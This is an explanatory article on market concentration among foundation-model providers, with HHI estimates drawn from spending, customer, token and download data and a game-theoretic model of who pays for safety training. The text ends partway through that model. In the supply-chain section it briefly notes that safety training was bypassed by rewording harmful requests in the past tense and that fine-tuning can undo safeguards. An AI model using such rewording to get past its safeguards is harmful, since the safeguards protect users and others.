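# Market concentration in foundation models and its effects on downstream safety

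## How foundation models reach other companies' products

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. Most companies that sell AI products, such as chatbots or coding tools, build them on a model they rent or download from a provider. Providers are organisations such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral that develop foundation models and offer them to others. Market concentration in foundation models means that a large share of these products depend on a few providers or a few models. The providers' decisions may then affect conduct in industries far from their own, and a fault in one model may appear in many products at once.

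Few companies provide foundation models, mainly because the models cost so much to develop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A travel agency that wants a chatbot can't afford this and doesn't need to, because it can build on a provider's model. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen et al., 2025) describes the resulting division of labour as ordinary specialisation, in which one organisation trains a general model, another adapts it, others supply data, and each of them saves money. Along this supply chain, "upstream" means closer to the source of the model and "downstream" means closer to the person who uses the product. A downstream developer is an organisation that builds on a provider's model.

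The supply chain for a foundation model can involve more companies than one would guess. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) collects published reports of dealings between AI organisations. One entry describes ByteDance, which develops its own AI models, accessing OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service.

### One chatbot, step by step

Suppose the travel agency wants its chatbot to answer customers' questions about bookings and refunds. Long before the agency gets involved, the provider collects text and images from across the internet, removes duplicates and filters out some of the harmful material. It then pretrains the model, which processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal settings (the weights) until the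 model predicts such material well. Safety choices start at this stage, and Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats. Only the provider and its data suppliers can decide what to filter, and hardly anyone else can check their decisions, since companies usually disclose little about their training data.

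Next the provider trains the model further on chosen examples and rewards the outputs that people prefer. Much of the behaviour that users recognise in a model, including its refusals, comes from this stage. Outsiders see more of this stage than of pretraining, because anyone with access can test what the finished model will and won't do. They can't see the provider's internal test results unless the provider publishes them. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have bypassed the safety training simply by rewording a harmful request in the past tense.

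The provider may then add filters that block harmful questions or answers. It also decides how to release the model, which largely determines what the agency can do.

With API access, the model stays on the computers of the provider or a cloud company. The agency's software sends each customer's question there and gets an answer back. The cheapest way to adapt such a model is a system prompt, a set of instructions that accompanies every conversation. The agency might tell the model to answer only questions about travel, be brief and never promise a refund. It may also connect the model to its booking records. According to *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025), the provider's instructions outrank the agency's, which outrank the customer's, and each party normally sees only the part it wrote. A provider that hosts the model could in principle read the agency's instructions,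 but it cannot know what the agency's refund rules ought to be.

Hidden instructions can change a model's answers. Neumann and colleagues tested six commercial models with 50 demographic descriptors, placing the same information about the audience in either the system prompt or the user's message. All six models described the groups with more bias when the information was in the system prompt, and the gap widened with model size. An agency that describes its typical customers in its instructions may therefore skew the answers without noticing, and the customer has no way to see that description.

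The agency can also pay the provider to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, say ten thousand old customer emails. The provider can screen the emails beforehand and still runs the fine-tuned model. The agency sees the model's answers but doesn't get its weights. Fine-tuning can undo part of the provider's safety training, sometimes even when the data look harmless.

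The agency can instead download an open-weight model and run it on its own or rented machines. It can then change anything, including the filters and the weights. The provider can't see the customers' questions or the agency's changes, and it can't recall the copy, which is why Bengio and colleagues warn that misuse of such models is harder to prevent and to trace. Open weights also let outside researchers study the model directly. The agency may also be downloading a derivative model, which somebody else has already altered. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) found that 42.8% of the models it traced relied on other models.

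The customer, at the far end, sees a text box with the agency's logo. She can affect safety a little, by phrasing a question carelessly or trying to talk the chatbot into a discount, but she usually can't tell which model is answering. Researchers also have trouble finding out. Ma and colleagues gathered 3,859 applications from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Only 2,008 of them listed the model they used, and 308 listed a dataset. Hugging Face is fairly open, so companies probably disclose less about the chatbots on their own websites.

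The provider may update the model after the chatbot goes live, and instructions that the agency tuned to the old version may not work as intended on the new one. Hopkins and colleagues call this dispersed control, which they formally define as a situation in which the downstream developer cannot undo some upstream change by any adjustment to its own component. The agency would then have to accept the new behaviour or find another supplier.

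Some faults also can't be traced to a single step. A model that handles ambiguous questions tolerably and a booking database with out-of-date fares may each pass their own tests but together quote a price that doesn't exist. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes such risks, which appear only when someone uses the combined system, and adds that suppliers tend not to share what they know about risks, most likely for commercial reasons.

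Even suppliers who share information may pass on a distorted version. Hopkins and colleagues simulated chains of small models in which each developer explained only its own model's output and the last developer had to combine the explanations. As the chain grew longer, the combined explanation drifted further from the true one, which someone with access to the whole chain could compute. In their mathematical analysis, the bound on the error grows exponentially with the number of links. These were toy networks on artificial data, so the result supports the mechanism but gives little indication of how large the problem is in a real product.

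### Few providers and few models

A market is concentrated when a few suppliers account for most of it. The usual measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), is the sum of the squared market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500, while one firm with 70% and three with 10% each score 5,200, so the index reflects dominance that a count of firms would miss. The score depends on how market share is defined. Cen and colleagues count business relationships reported in public documents, and they expect that shares of revenue would show more concentration.

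Concentration on one provider differs from concentration on one model. Suppose ten travel agencies all buy from one provider but use five of its models between them. The provider's contract terms bind all ten, and all ten would lose their chatbots if it closed its service, but a flaw peculiar to one model would affect only some of them. If all ten had instead downloaded the same open-weight model, its developer couldn't shut off their copies and would have little control over how they use it, but every copy would contain any flaw in the weights. When several cloud companies resell the same model, the market can also look varied to buyers while depending on that one model.

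*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that foundation models are trained on heavily overlapping data, which could give rival providers' products some of the same weaknesses. An HHI calculated from providers' sales would not reflect this overlap.

*Who will provide AI to the world?* (Hopkins, Ilyas and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons the market might stay concentrated: returns to scale, the data that a popular service collects from its users, and lock-in. Developers adapt a product to the quirks of its underlying model, so switching to a competitor's model may mean rewriting and retesting much of the product. Hopkins, Ilyas and colleagues thought it was too early to say whether the market would stay concentrated.

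### What can go wrong in a downstream product

Downstream safety is how reliably a product built on a foundation model avoids causing harm. The travel agency's chatbot could fail in at least three ways. It may give a wrong or harmful answer to an honest question, such as by inventing a refund rule. It may fail to resist misuse, such as when someone coaxes it into revealing another customer's itinerary. It may also be unavailable on the day a storm grounds half the flights, because the provider has an outage or has withdrawn the model.

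A measure that helps with one of these can hurt another. A provider that pulls a model after discovering a serious flaw protects people from misuse but leaves the agency without a chatbot that afternoon. Stricter refusals may block both a fraudster and a customer with an odd but legitimate request. Anyone who claims that concentration is good or bad for "safety" therefore needs to specify which part they mean.

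### Two claims and the case against them

People who worry about concentration tend to make two claims. The first is that whoever controls the base models (the foundation models from which particular products are made) can set norms for everyone downstream. A provider writes an acceptable use policy, which sets contract terms on what customers may do with its model, and decides which requests the model refuses, how much access costs and when to retire a version. These rules would have little influence on a customer that could switch providers in an afternoon, but a customer that needs months to switch will probably adjust its practices to fit them. The claim therefore depends on how hard it is to switch, and on whether large customers can negotiate exceptions that small ones can't.

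The other claim is that products inherit the strengths and faults of their base model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, states that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields that together affect billions of users. Bengio and colleagues call these models "single points of failure" because a fault in one can spread to every application that depends on it. The previous edition (2025) raised the same concern and noted how little research there was on predicting or mitigating such failures.

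The passage carefully summarizes why shared dependence could be dangerous, but it doesn't count how many hospitals or banks rely on the same model or estimate how often a fault in a model becomes a fault in the products built on it. The figure beside it counts notable models by country of origin, which doesn't measure dependence.

"Inherit" may also be too simple a word, because a base model can constrain a product without passing its own properties on intact. Hopkins and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers that distinguished water birds from land birds. They trained base models with penalties of varying strength for treating pictures differently according to the background, then fine-tuned them with separate penalties, producing over 10,000 models. Fine-tuning could undo the base model's fairness, but the stronger the base model's constraint, the worse the trade-off between accuracy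 and fairness in the fine-tuned models. The base developer's choice of penalty affected that trade-off more than the downstream developer's did. The downstream developer in this experiment retrained only the last layer of a small network, so a company that fine-tunes a whole language model has more scope to change its behaviour.

The opposite view is that a few well-run providers may be easier to make safe than thousands of small ones. Good safety training needs scarce specialists and a lot of testing. The travel agency could never afford that, but a large provider can spread the cost over all its customers. When somebody finds a flaw in a model that customers reach through an API, the provider can fix it for all of them at once. A regulator with a small staff can also inspect five companies far more thoroughly than five thousand. One could also argue that fewer rivals would mean safer models,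 because a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. Bengio and colleagues describe that risk but don't draw that conclusion.

*AI Supply Chains* offers some support on different grounds, arguing that where one organisation controls every component, its teams can resolve a fault without the barriers that exist between companies. Strictly, this supports having one company own the whole chain, which differs from having a few providers serve thousands of independent customers. By contrast, Hopkins and colleagues argue in a 2023 post that when a widely used model fails in a concentrated market, competition puts little pressure on the provider to restore it quickly.

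Suppose a thousand travel agencies each run a chatbot on their own model, and each chatbot fails on 5% of days, independently of the others. On a typical day about fifty are down, and a stranded traveller can try a competitor. If all thousand agencies instead used one better model that failed on 1% of days, the average agency would have a fifth as many failures, but on three or four days a year every chatbot would be down at once and travellers would have no competitor to try. The case for relying on a few good providers depends on whether their failure rate is really lower and whether those simultaneous failures are tolerable.

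## Market data on how concentrated supply is

Nobody has complete sales figures for foundation models. Venture capital firms survey buyers, payment companies count their own customers' transactions, and model-sharing platforms count downloads. The leading company differs from source to source, mostly because the sources measure different things.

### Why market shares are hard to measure

Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, examines four possible measures of market share: sales revenue, token volume, model downloads and web traffic. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, and providers usually bill by the token. Thomas concludes that comparable data covering the whole market are hard to get because companies use models in so many different ways.

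If the travel agency from the previous section pays Anthropic for API access, its payments count towards Anthropic's turnover and its customers' questions count towards Anthropic's token volume. But the agency downloads nothing and its customers never visit Anthropic's website, so it is missing from the download and traffic figures. If it instead runs Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen on its own machines, it may appear as a single download, whether the chatbot answers ten questions a day or ten thousand. Alibaba earns nothing, and nobody outside the agency knows how many tokens it used.

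Competition lawyers normally define a market, measure shares, and then judge whether anyone has market power. Thomas argues that when shares can't be measured properly, these steps merge into one general analysis of competition, and he calls for more surveys. Aoki (2026), in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, would replace the single share figure with a dashboard of separate indices for market power, entry and scaling, innovation, market mobility, switching, and access to strategic inputs. The weights would differ across technologies and over time. This approach seems sensible, but two analysts who choose different weights could reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

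The best measure also depends on the question. Spending roughly indicates how much influence a provider has over its customers. A count of the products built on a model, including those that use it for free, is a better guide to how far a flaw in the model's weights could spread.

### Spending

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm whose spending estimates are widely quoted, puts Anthropic's share of enterprise API spending at 55%, OpenAI's at 31% and Google's at 9% in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026). A year earlier the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and the report's web page carries a banner congratulating Anthropic on its stock market listing.

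The main data come from a survey by the polling company Morning Consult. In September 2026, it questioned 400 decision-makers at US companies who together controlled just over $4 billion of AI spending, according to *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). Menlo estimates that enterprises spend $177 billion a year on deploying AI, so the survey directly covers only about 2% of the total.

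Menlo's shares are enough to calculate the HHI:

55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

The remaining 5% of the market adds at most 5² = 25, if one company has all of it. For the year before:

40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770

The remaining 12% adds at most 144 points, so the index rose by more than 1,150 points in a year. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. That number fell from about 3.5 to about 2.5.

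The 2023 merger guidelines from the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission classify a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is above 1,800. The agencies use this threshold to screen mergers, so leading firms break no rule by growing enough to push a market past it.

Menlo's stake in Anthropic is a reason to doubt the 55% figure, but the result doesn't depend much on it. If ten of Anthropic's points belonged to OpenAI, the index would still be 45² + 41² + 9² = 3,787. If the three providers split their combined 95% equally, it would be about 3,008. The index could fall below 1,800 only if their combined share were below about 73%.

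The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, depends heavily on who counts as the supplier. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) gives shares of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023 as 39% for OpenAI, 30% for Microsoft and 7% for Google DeepMind. Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. The two companies add 39² + 30² = 2,421 points to the index if counted separately, but 69² = 4,761 if counted as one source of models. The lower figure is more useful for studying contract terms, since Microsoft wrote its own, and the higher one for studying flaws in GPT-4.

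### Numbers of paying customers

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, can see which AI providers its customers pay. Its data covers over 85,000 US businesses, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8% of these businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models.

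These percentages aren't market shares, because a business can pay several providers. Only 56.8% of the businesses paid for any AI, but the figures for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% paid both. That is about half of the businesses that bought AI. Many customers could therefore turn to a second supplier they already pay, although a company whose programmers use Claude and whose chatbot runs on GPT can't necessarily swap the two.

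Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is four points in Ramp's data and 24 points in Menlo's. Both may be right, because Ramp counts each customer equally, while Menlo measures share of spending, which mostly reflects the choices of a few heavy spenders. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues. The median company in that top 1% spends $10,200 per employee per month, compared with $16.32 for the median company overall. This concentration also makes Menlo's survey less reliable, since a sample of 400 could easily include a few too many or too few heavy spenders.

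Ramp's data do not capture the use of free open-weight models, because a business that runs one pays no provider. A business that buys a finished chatbot appears in the data as a customer of the chatbot's seller. Ramp's customers may also differ from American businesses in general.

A survey by the technology news site VentureBeat, reported in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026), gives yet another ranking. It covers the main platforms enterprises use to build AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Of 162 enterprises, 33% named OpenAI's, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's. The sample is small (Anthropic's 11% is 18 companies), and a company's choice of building tools doesn't show how much it spends on models. Still, Google ranks second here with about a quarter of respondents, while Menlo puts its market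 share below a tenth.

### Tokens and types of use

OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of models through one platform and records how many tokens each model processes. Menlo Ventures reports that agents account for 80% of tokens on OpenRouter, about seven times as many as people use directly.

Spending is also concentrated in a few uses. Menlo estimates that coding tools ($34.0 billion) and chatbots ($25.0 billion) make up 76% of the market for AI applications, while healthcare accounts for $3.7 billion, or about 5%. In Ramp's data, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026. Customer service and support made up 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. The overall provider shares therefore largely reflect which models programmers prefer. Neither dataset has provider shares for hospitals or banks, which could depend on one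 provider more or less heavily than the overall figures suggest.

The leader among open-weight models can change quickly, according to OpenRouter's figures. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of about 1,500 open-weight language models, uses OpenRouter's monthly data on the ten most used. Meta's models had 37.4% of the tokens in January 2025 and none by August. The Chinese company DeepSeek reached 75.6% in June 2025 and fell to 31.1% by January 2026. The phone maker Xiaomi released a model in December 2025 that had 27.2% of the tokens a month later.

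These swings do not measure changes in shares of the whole market. The data cover only the ten leading models each month, so an organisation whose users are spread over many models can vanish from the count. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) considered using OpenRouter's data in *Economies of Open Intelligence* but decided against it, objecting that its selection of models and its user base are limited and that its figures favour models that have no API elsewhere. OpenRouter's users also chose a service that makes it easy to change models, so they probably switch more readily than a company with one provider built into its product.

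### Downloads and derivative models

For models that people run themselves, the main evidence is download counts from Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand recorded 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026 across all the models they track. Qwen had 942 million of these, or about 46%, and Meta's Llama came second with 476 million.

A download here is any request for a model's files, including requests from automated tests that repeatedly fetch the same small model. But a large company may download a model once and serve millions of people from its own copy. Both effects raise small models' share of downloads. About three quarters of the downloads were of models with under 10 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and Qwen leads in that range with 44%. DeepSeek leads among models with over 250 billion parameters, with 47%. Lambert and Brand acknowledge these problems but find that the other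 usage data follow similar trends.

They also count new derivative models, using a Hugging Face tag that records which model each was made from. They leave out derivatives with five or fewer downloads and versions that only repackage a model for use on personal computers. In February 2026, 69% of new derivatives descended from Qwen and 11% from Llama. A few companies have dominated this measure throughout, but the leaders have changed. The French company Mistral peaked at 57% in December 2023 and Meta at 44% in August 2024. Qwen's share was 1% at the start of 2024 and was still rising when Meta peaked.

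Longpre and colleagues got a very different result from Hugging Face's internal records. Their data cover 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models of all kinds, including image generators, speech recognition models and text classifiers. They counted one download per user per day. For most purposes, they also counted only models less than a year old, because old software keeps downloading old models that nobody really uses. In the year to August 2025, DeepSeek and Qwen together accounted for only 14% of downloads.

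Qwen has 46% of downloads in Lambert and Brand's study, but Qwen and DeepSeek together have only 14% in the study by Longpre and colleagues. The studies cover different dates, but the gap probably has more to do with how they define the market. Lambert and Brand compare only language models, whereas Longpre and colleagues also count thousands of tools that do other jobs. Intermediaries also complicate the count. In the study by Longpre and colleagues, three groups that convert other developers' models into more convenient formats had over 22% of recent downloads. An analyst can credit a download of a converted copy of Qwen to either the group that converted it or Alibaba. Crediting Alibaba makes more sense when the question is about inherited flaws.

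Longpre and colleagues also calculated the HHI over time. In 2021 it was around 3,000 to 6,000, depending on whether they counted countries or developers. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads at that point. The HHI fell as volunteers adapted image generators such as Stable Diffusion, especially steeply in early 2024, and began rising again in 2025. They suggest that concentration moves in cycles, in which a new technology makes the market less concentrated and the leaders in the next technology concentrate it again. Five years of data can cover only one such cycle, so this is more a hypothesis than a finding.

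### Root models

Ma and colleagues also traced the family trees of the models used by the 3,859 applications described in the previous section. They started with 2,975 models and used a program to find their ancestors and descendants through fine-tuning records, for a total of 109,211 models. Of these, 98,436 (90.1%) descend from 161 root models, an average of over 600 each.

The 90.1% partly reflects the method, because a search that collects every descendant of the models it starts from will gather large families. The sample also counts models regardless of how much they are used, and many fine-tuned models on Hugging Face have hardly any users.

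The models that applications used directly were much less concentrated. Of these 2,975 models, 2,059 appeared in only one application. The most popular, the image generator FLUX.1-dev, appeared in 64, or about 3% of the applications that listed a model. A regulator who looked only at the models' names would see great variety, and would have to trace their ancestry to find what they have in common. Tracing ancestry doesn't measure how much of a root model's behaviour survives several rounds of fine-tuning.

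### How the measures clash

Open-weight models had 19% of usage in Menlo's 2026 data but only 4% of spending. Press accounts differ over what the 19% covers. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) describes it as a share of the tokens that US enterprises use, while *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (财联社, 2026) describes it as a share of tokens on platforms.

Price accounts for the difference between usage and spending. A million tokens cost an average of $0.13 on open-weight models and $0.70 on closed models, whose weights the provider keeps to itself. Open-weight models' share of spending should therefore be

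(19 × 0.13) / (19 × 0.13 + 81 × 0.70) ≈ 4%

which matches Menlo's figure. A year earlier open-weight models had 11% of usage and 6% of spending, so their share of the work grew while their share of the money shrank. Anyone who judges dependence by revenue will miss most of this growth.

The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) states that three providers account for roughly 88% of API "usage" among US enterprises. That figure probably measures spending rather than usage, because Menlo's spending shares for 2025 also add up to 88%. The article's author works at Reflection, which develops open-weight models and would benefit if companies relied less on closed ones.

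The figures for Qwen conflict even more. It was the base of 69% of new derivatives in February 2026, but in Menlo's September survey it received about 3% of US enterprise spending on open-weight models. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, received 61%, followed by DeepSeek with 15%, Zhipu's GLM with 11% and Llama with 7%. The seven months between the two figures may explain some of the difference. Qwen is also popular for its small models, which a developer can download for free and run on one computer. A model as large as Kimi needs expensive machines, so most companies pay someone to run it for them, and spending surveys include those payments.

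The HHI can be calculated for each of these markets, with a range where the shares of the smallest suppliers are unknown.

| Market | Leader | HHI | Equal firms with the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise API spending, 2025 (Menlo Ventures) | Anthropic, 40% | 2,770–2,914 | about 3.5 |
| Enterprise API spending, 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | Anthropic, 55% | 4,067–4,092 | about 2.5 |
| US enterprise spending on open-weight models, 2026 (岳, from Menlo's survey) | Kimi, 61% | 4,125–4,134 | about 2.4 |
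| New derivatives on Hugging Face, February 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | Qwen, 69% | 4,882–5,282 | about 2 |

All of these scores are far above 1,800, but each of the three kinds of market has a different leader. Anthropic's contract terms apply to a large part of enterprise API spending, but not to someone fine-tuning Qwen at home. A flaw in Qwen's weights could spread to thousands of derivative models without affecting most of what large companies buy. The table doesn't show whether Claude, Kimi and Qwen would fail on the same cases, which matters a great deal to a customer who uses one as a backup for another.

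Relatively few developers alter the models they use. 观察者网 reports that in Menlo's survey, 10% of AI developers trained a model further in 2026, up from 6% the year before, and 91% of those relied on an outside partner to do it. One example is the US company Cursor, which built its coding product on a Chinese open-weight model. A Cursor user could therefore depend on a Chinese developer's training choices without dealing with that developer.

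### Why supply concentrates

The basic cause of this concentration is the cost of training. A provider has to pay for chips, data and researchers before it earns anything, and it pays the same whether the finished model has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If training costs $500 million, a provider with one million customers must recover $500 from each, while one with fifty million must recover only $10. This economy of scale lets the larger provider charge less or spend more on its next model.

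Foundation model providers also benefit from economies of scope, meaning it costs less to make several products together than separately. The same model can write code, summarise medical notes and answer questions about refunds, so a provider can spread the cost of training over many industries. A company that trains a model only for travel agencies has to recover the whole cost from them.

Korinek and Vipra expect these economies to push the market towards concentration, and worry about tipping, in which one company's lead becomes self-reinforcing. A leading provider has more revenue to spend on its next model and more users whose behaviour it can learn from. But when they wrote in November 2024, they saw fierce competition. Sixteen laboratories had models better than the original GPT-4, and in blind comparisons users preferred the top model to the fourth-ranked one only about 58% of the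 time. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra compared this to Bertrand competition, where firms with near-identical products undercut each other until price falls to cost.

Market shares since then loosely fit their prediction. Spending by model developer was very concentrated at the end of 2023, less concentrated in 2025 and more concentrated again in 2026. But the 2023 figures cover all of generative AI, while Menlo's cover only enterprise APIs, so the apparent dip in concentration may partly reflect that difference.

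Korinek and Vipra are also concerned about vertical integration, in which one company owns or controls several steps of the supply chain. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and both Alphabet and Amazon have invested in Anthropic. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the startup Inflection in a deal that included a $650 million licence fee. Korinek and Vipra call such deals "acquisitions-by-proxy". Providers also need graphics processors to train and run their models, and the two cite an estimate that Nvidia supplied 98% of those in data centres.

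Providers have since expanded downstream too. Menlo Ventures estimates that sales of the AI laboratories' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. It attributes the $24 billion to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and puts it at 70% of the AI coding market. An independent coding company may now buy its model from its largest competitor, which gives the provider a commercial reason to tighten terms or raise prices. Independent companies have still grown so far, with the rest of the coding market nearly tripling to $10 billion.

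### What pulls the other way

Hovenkamp (2026), in *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products*, doubts that a high share means much in markets like this one. Many digital products are free, and customers can switch cheaply or use several suppliers at once, so shares can shift abruptly. He cites the growth of Grok and DeepSeek as evidence that dominant positions are vulnerable. Ramp's data provide further evidence, since the share of businesses paying SpaceXAI rose by 2.2 percentage points in one month. xAI, which first developed Grok, reached the top three on a leading ranking within 17 months of its founding in 2023. Korinek and Vipra conclude that the market is contestable for anyone willing to spend enough, though very few can afford to.

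Google's share of API spending could have fallen from 21% to 9% without any customers leaving. Menlo estimates that total AI deployment spending grew 5.4-fold over the same year. If API spending grew at that rate, Google's API revenue from enterprises more than doubled even as its share fell. Most of the new spending went to Anthropic and OpenAI, which is weaker evidence of low switching costs than existing customers leaving Google would be. Developers can also be locked in because a product tuned to one model is costly to move to another.

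Kharazian reports that the average price per million tokens dropped by 21% in a single month in autumn 2026, and expects new entrants to speed up the decline. Cheaper tokens help downstream developers but don't necessarily make the market less concentrated. When margins are thin, only a provider with enormous sales can recover large training costs, so a price war could reduce the number of providers.

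Open-weight models limit what closed providers can charge. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that they trail the best closed models by about four months. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but Epoch AI, a research group it cites, has a similar estimate. In October 2026 Meta released an open-weight model three days after its first closed frontier model. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, argues that open models don't need a large market share to set prices, because customers who could switch to one can bargain even if they never do switch. This argument is about price. A hospital that needs the most capable model can't credibly threaten to switch to one that is four months behind. In Ramp's data, the top models' share of spending rose slightly in October 2026, to 69.5%.

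The think tank cep revisited its study of competition in generative AI after two years and found foundation models "notably more competitive" than it had anticipated. It had feared that one company would take the market, but it found several strong rivals, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This finding is compatible with an HHI above 4,000, because three or four companies can compete hard on price and quality while almost all their customers depend on one of them. That dependence matters for downstream safety even when the companies do compete.

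*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) argues that the structure of the market isn't settled and will depend on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. These two factors give four scenarios. If models are interchangeable and cheap to build, they become like generic medicines. If they are interchangeable but expensive, they resemble crude oil, a uniform product that only giant companies can extract. If they differ but are cheap to build, many specialists each lead in their own field. If they differ and are expensive, a few large technology companies dominate, and Gahntz thinks only this case justifies the valuations of the leading AI laboratories.

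So far, falling prices and the four-month lag suggest that models are becoming interchangeable, but the growing share of money going to Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that customers still see a difference worth paying for. Gahntz finds a risk of excessive concentration in all four scenarios, though in different parts of the supply chain. The companies that supply chips and computing power do well in every scenario. Even if models become as cheap and plentiful as generic medicines, most of the dozens available to the travel agency could still run on the same few companies' machines.

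## Economic models of who pays for safety

A model provider and a travel agency can both make the agency's chatbot safer. The provider can train the underlying model to admit when it doesn't know a rule, which helps all its customers. The agency can fine-tune the model on its own refund cases, which helps only the agency. Both options cost money, and each company would rather the other paid. Economists analyse such situations with game theory, specifying who moves when and what each party gains, then looking for an equilibrium, where no party could do better by changing only its own choice. The models so far rest on assumed numbers rather than sales or accident data, so economists can use them to work out what follows from an assumption, but not how large an effect is in practice.

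### One provider and many competing firms

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to m competing firms, with travel agencies and their chatbots as the example. The game has four stages:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do, n.
2. The provider bargains with each firm separately over the access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training of its own to add, k.
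4. The firms decide how much to produce, and prices adjust until everything sells.

Each party anticipates the later stages. Tsoy assumes that an accident, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice about a cancellation, loses the firm money or damages its reputation but does not directly harm the provider. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, because firms will pay more for a model that causes fewer accidents.

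More safety training makes accidents rarer, but with diminishing returns. A firm's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, b is the avoidable accident cost, and β sets how quickly training reduces it. The firm's own safety data count in full, but the provider's n examples count only as n^ρ, where ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well they transfer to the firm's task. With ρ = 0.5, a hundred of the provider's examples help a travel agency as much as ten of its own. The provider pays for those examples only once, and they help every other agency just as much.

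A firm adds safety training until one more unit would save it less than the unit's cost, λ. This gives

k = max(0, K − n^ρ), where K = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

K is the firm's target, the total safety level beyond which further training isn't worth its cost to the firm. If the provider has already reached K, the firm adds nothing. Otherwise the firm trains the model up to exactly K, so a provider that does less safety training raises its customers' costs but doesn't make their products less safe.

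The term A is the profit a firm gains when its unit cost falls by one:

A = 2(2 + γ(m − 2))Mq / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1)))

M is the size of the market, q is what each firm sells per consumer, and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the firms' products are. Each firm sells less per consumer when there are more firms or their products are more similar.

In the bargaining stage, each firm and the provider split the gain from their deal, taking the other deals as given. The provider's share of the gain is φ, its bargaining power. If firms pay a flat subscription on top of the cost of running the model, and still do some safety training themselves, the provider chooses

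n = (mφρλ/λp)^(1/(1−ρ))

where λp is the provider's cost per unit of training. Given how the firms respond, the industry as a whole would earn most at

n = (mρλ/λp)^(1/(1−ρ))

One more unit of training by the provider saves money for all m firms, but the provider collects only a fraction φ of that saving and pays the whole cost. It settles the fees after the training, when it can no longer withhold the work. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem because the firms would together be willing to pay for more training but cannot do so when each negotiates separately.

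### A worked example with forty agencies

Suppose forty travel agencies pay by subscription, φ and ρ are both 0.5, and a unit of training costs 1 for everyone. The provider then chooses

n = (40 × 0.5 × 0.5)² = 10² = 100

while the industry would gain most at

n = (40 × 0.5)² = 20² = 400

At n = 100 the provider's work is worth √100 = 10 units to each agency, and at n = 400 it is worth 20. The extra 300 units would therefore save each agency 10 units of its own training, or 400 across all forty, for a net gain of 100. With φ = 0.5 the provider could collect only 200 of the 400, which doesn't cover its extra 300. Every agency would be willing to pay an equal share of the extra cost, 7.5 units, to save 10, provided that the others paid too.

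If each agency's target K is 30, it adds 20 units of training in the first case and 10 in the second, so its chatbot is equally safe in both. In this example, the provider's underinvestment makes safety more expensive but doesn't reduce it.

A provider with more bargaining power would do more of the work. In this example n = 400φ², so the provider would choose 256 at φ = 0.8 and 400, the best level for the industry, at φ = 1. A powerful provider therefore need not neglect safety, although the agencies would hand over nearly all their gains from the model.

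The type of fee also affects how much safety the provider chooses. A per-token fee raises the agency's cost of serving each extra customer, which puts it at a disadvantage against its rivals. Each dollar of token fees therefore reduces the agency's profit by more than a dollar, so the provider can't collect as much from a safer model. With γ = 0.5, the provider's choice falls from 100 to about 59.

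The provider's decision can affect the safety of the product if the agencies' own target is low. The provider may then do so much that they add nothing, and its choice becomes

n = (mφρβbA/λp)^(1/(1+ρβ))

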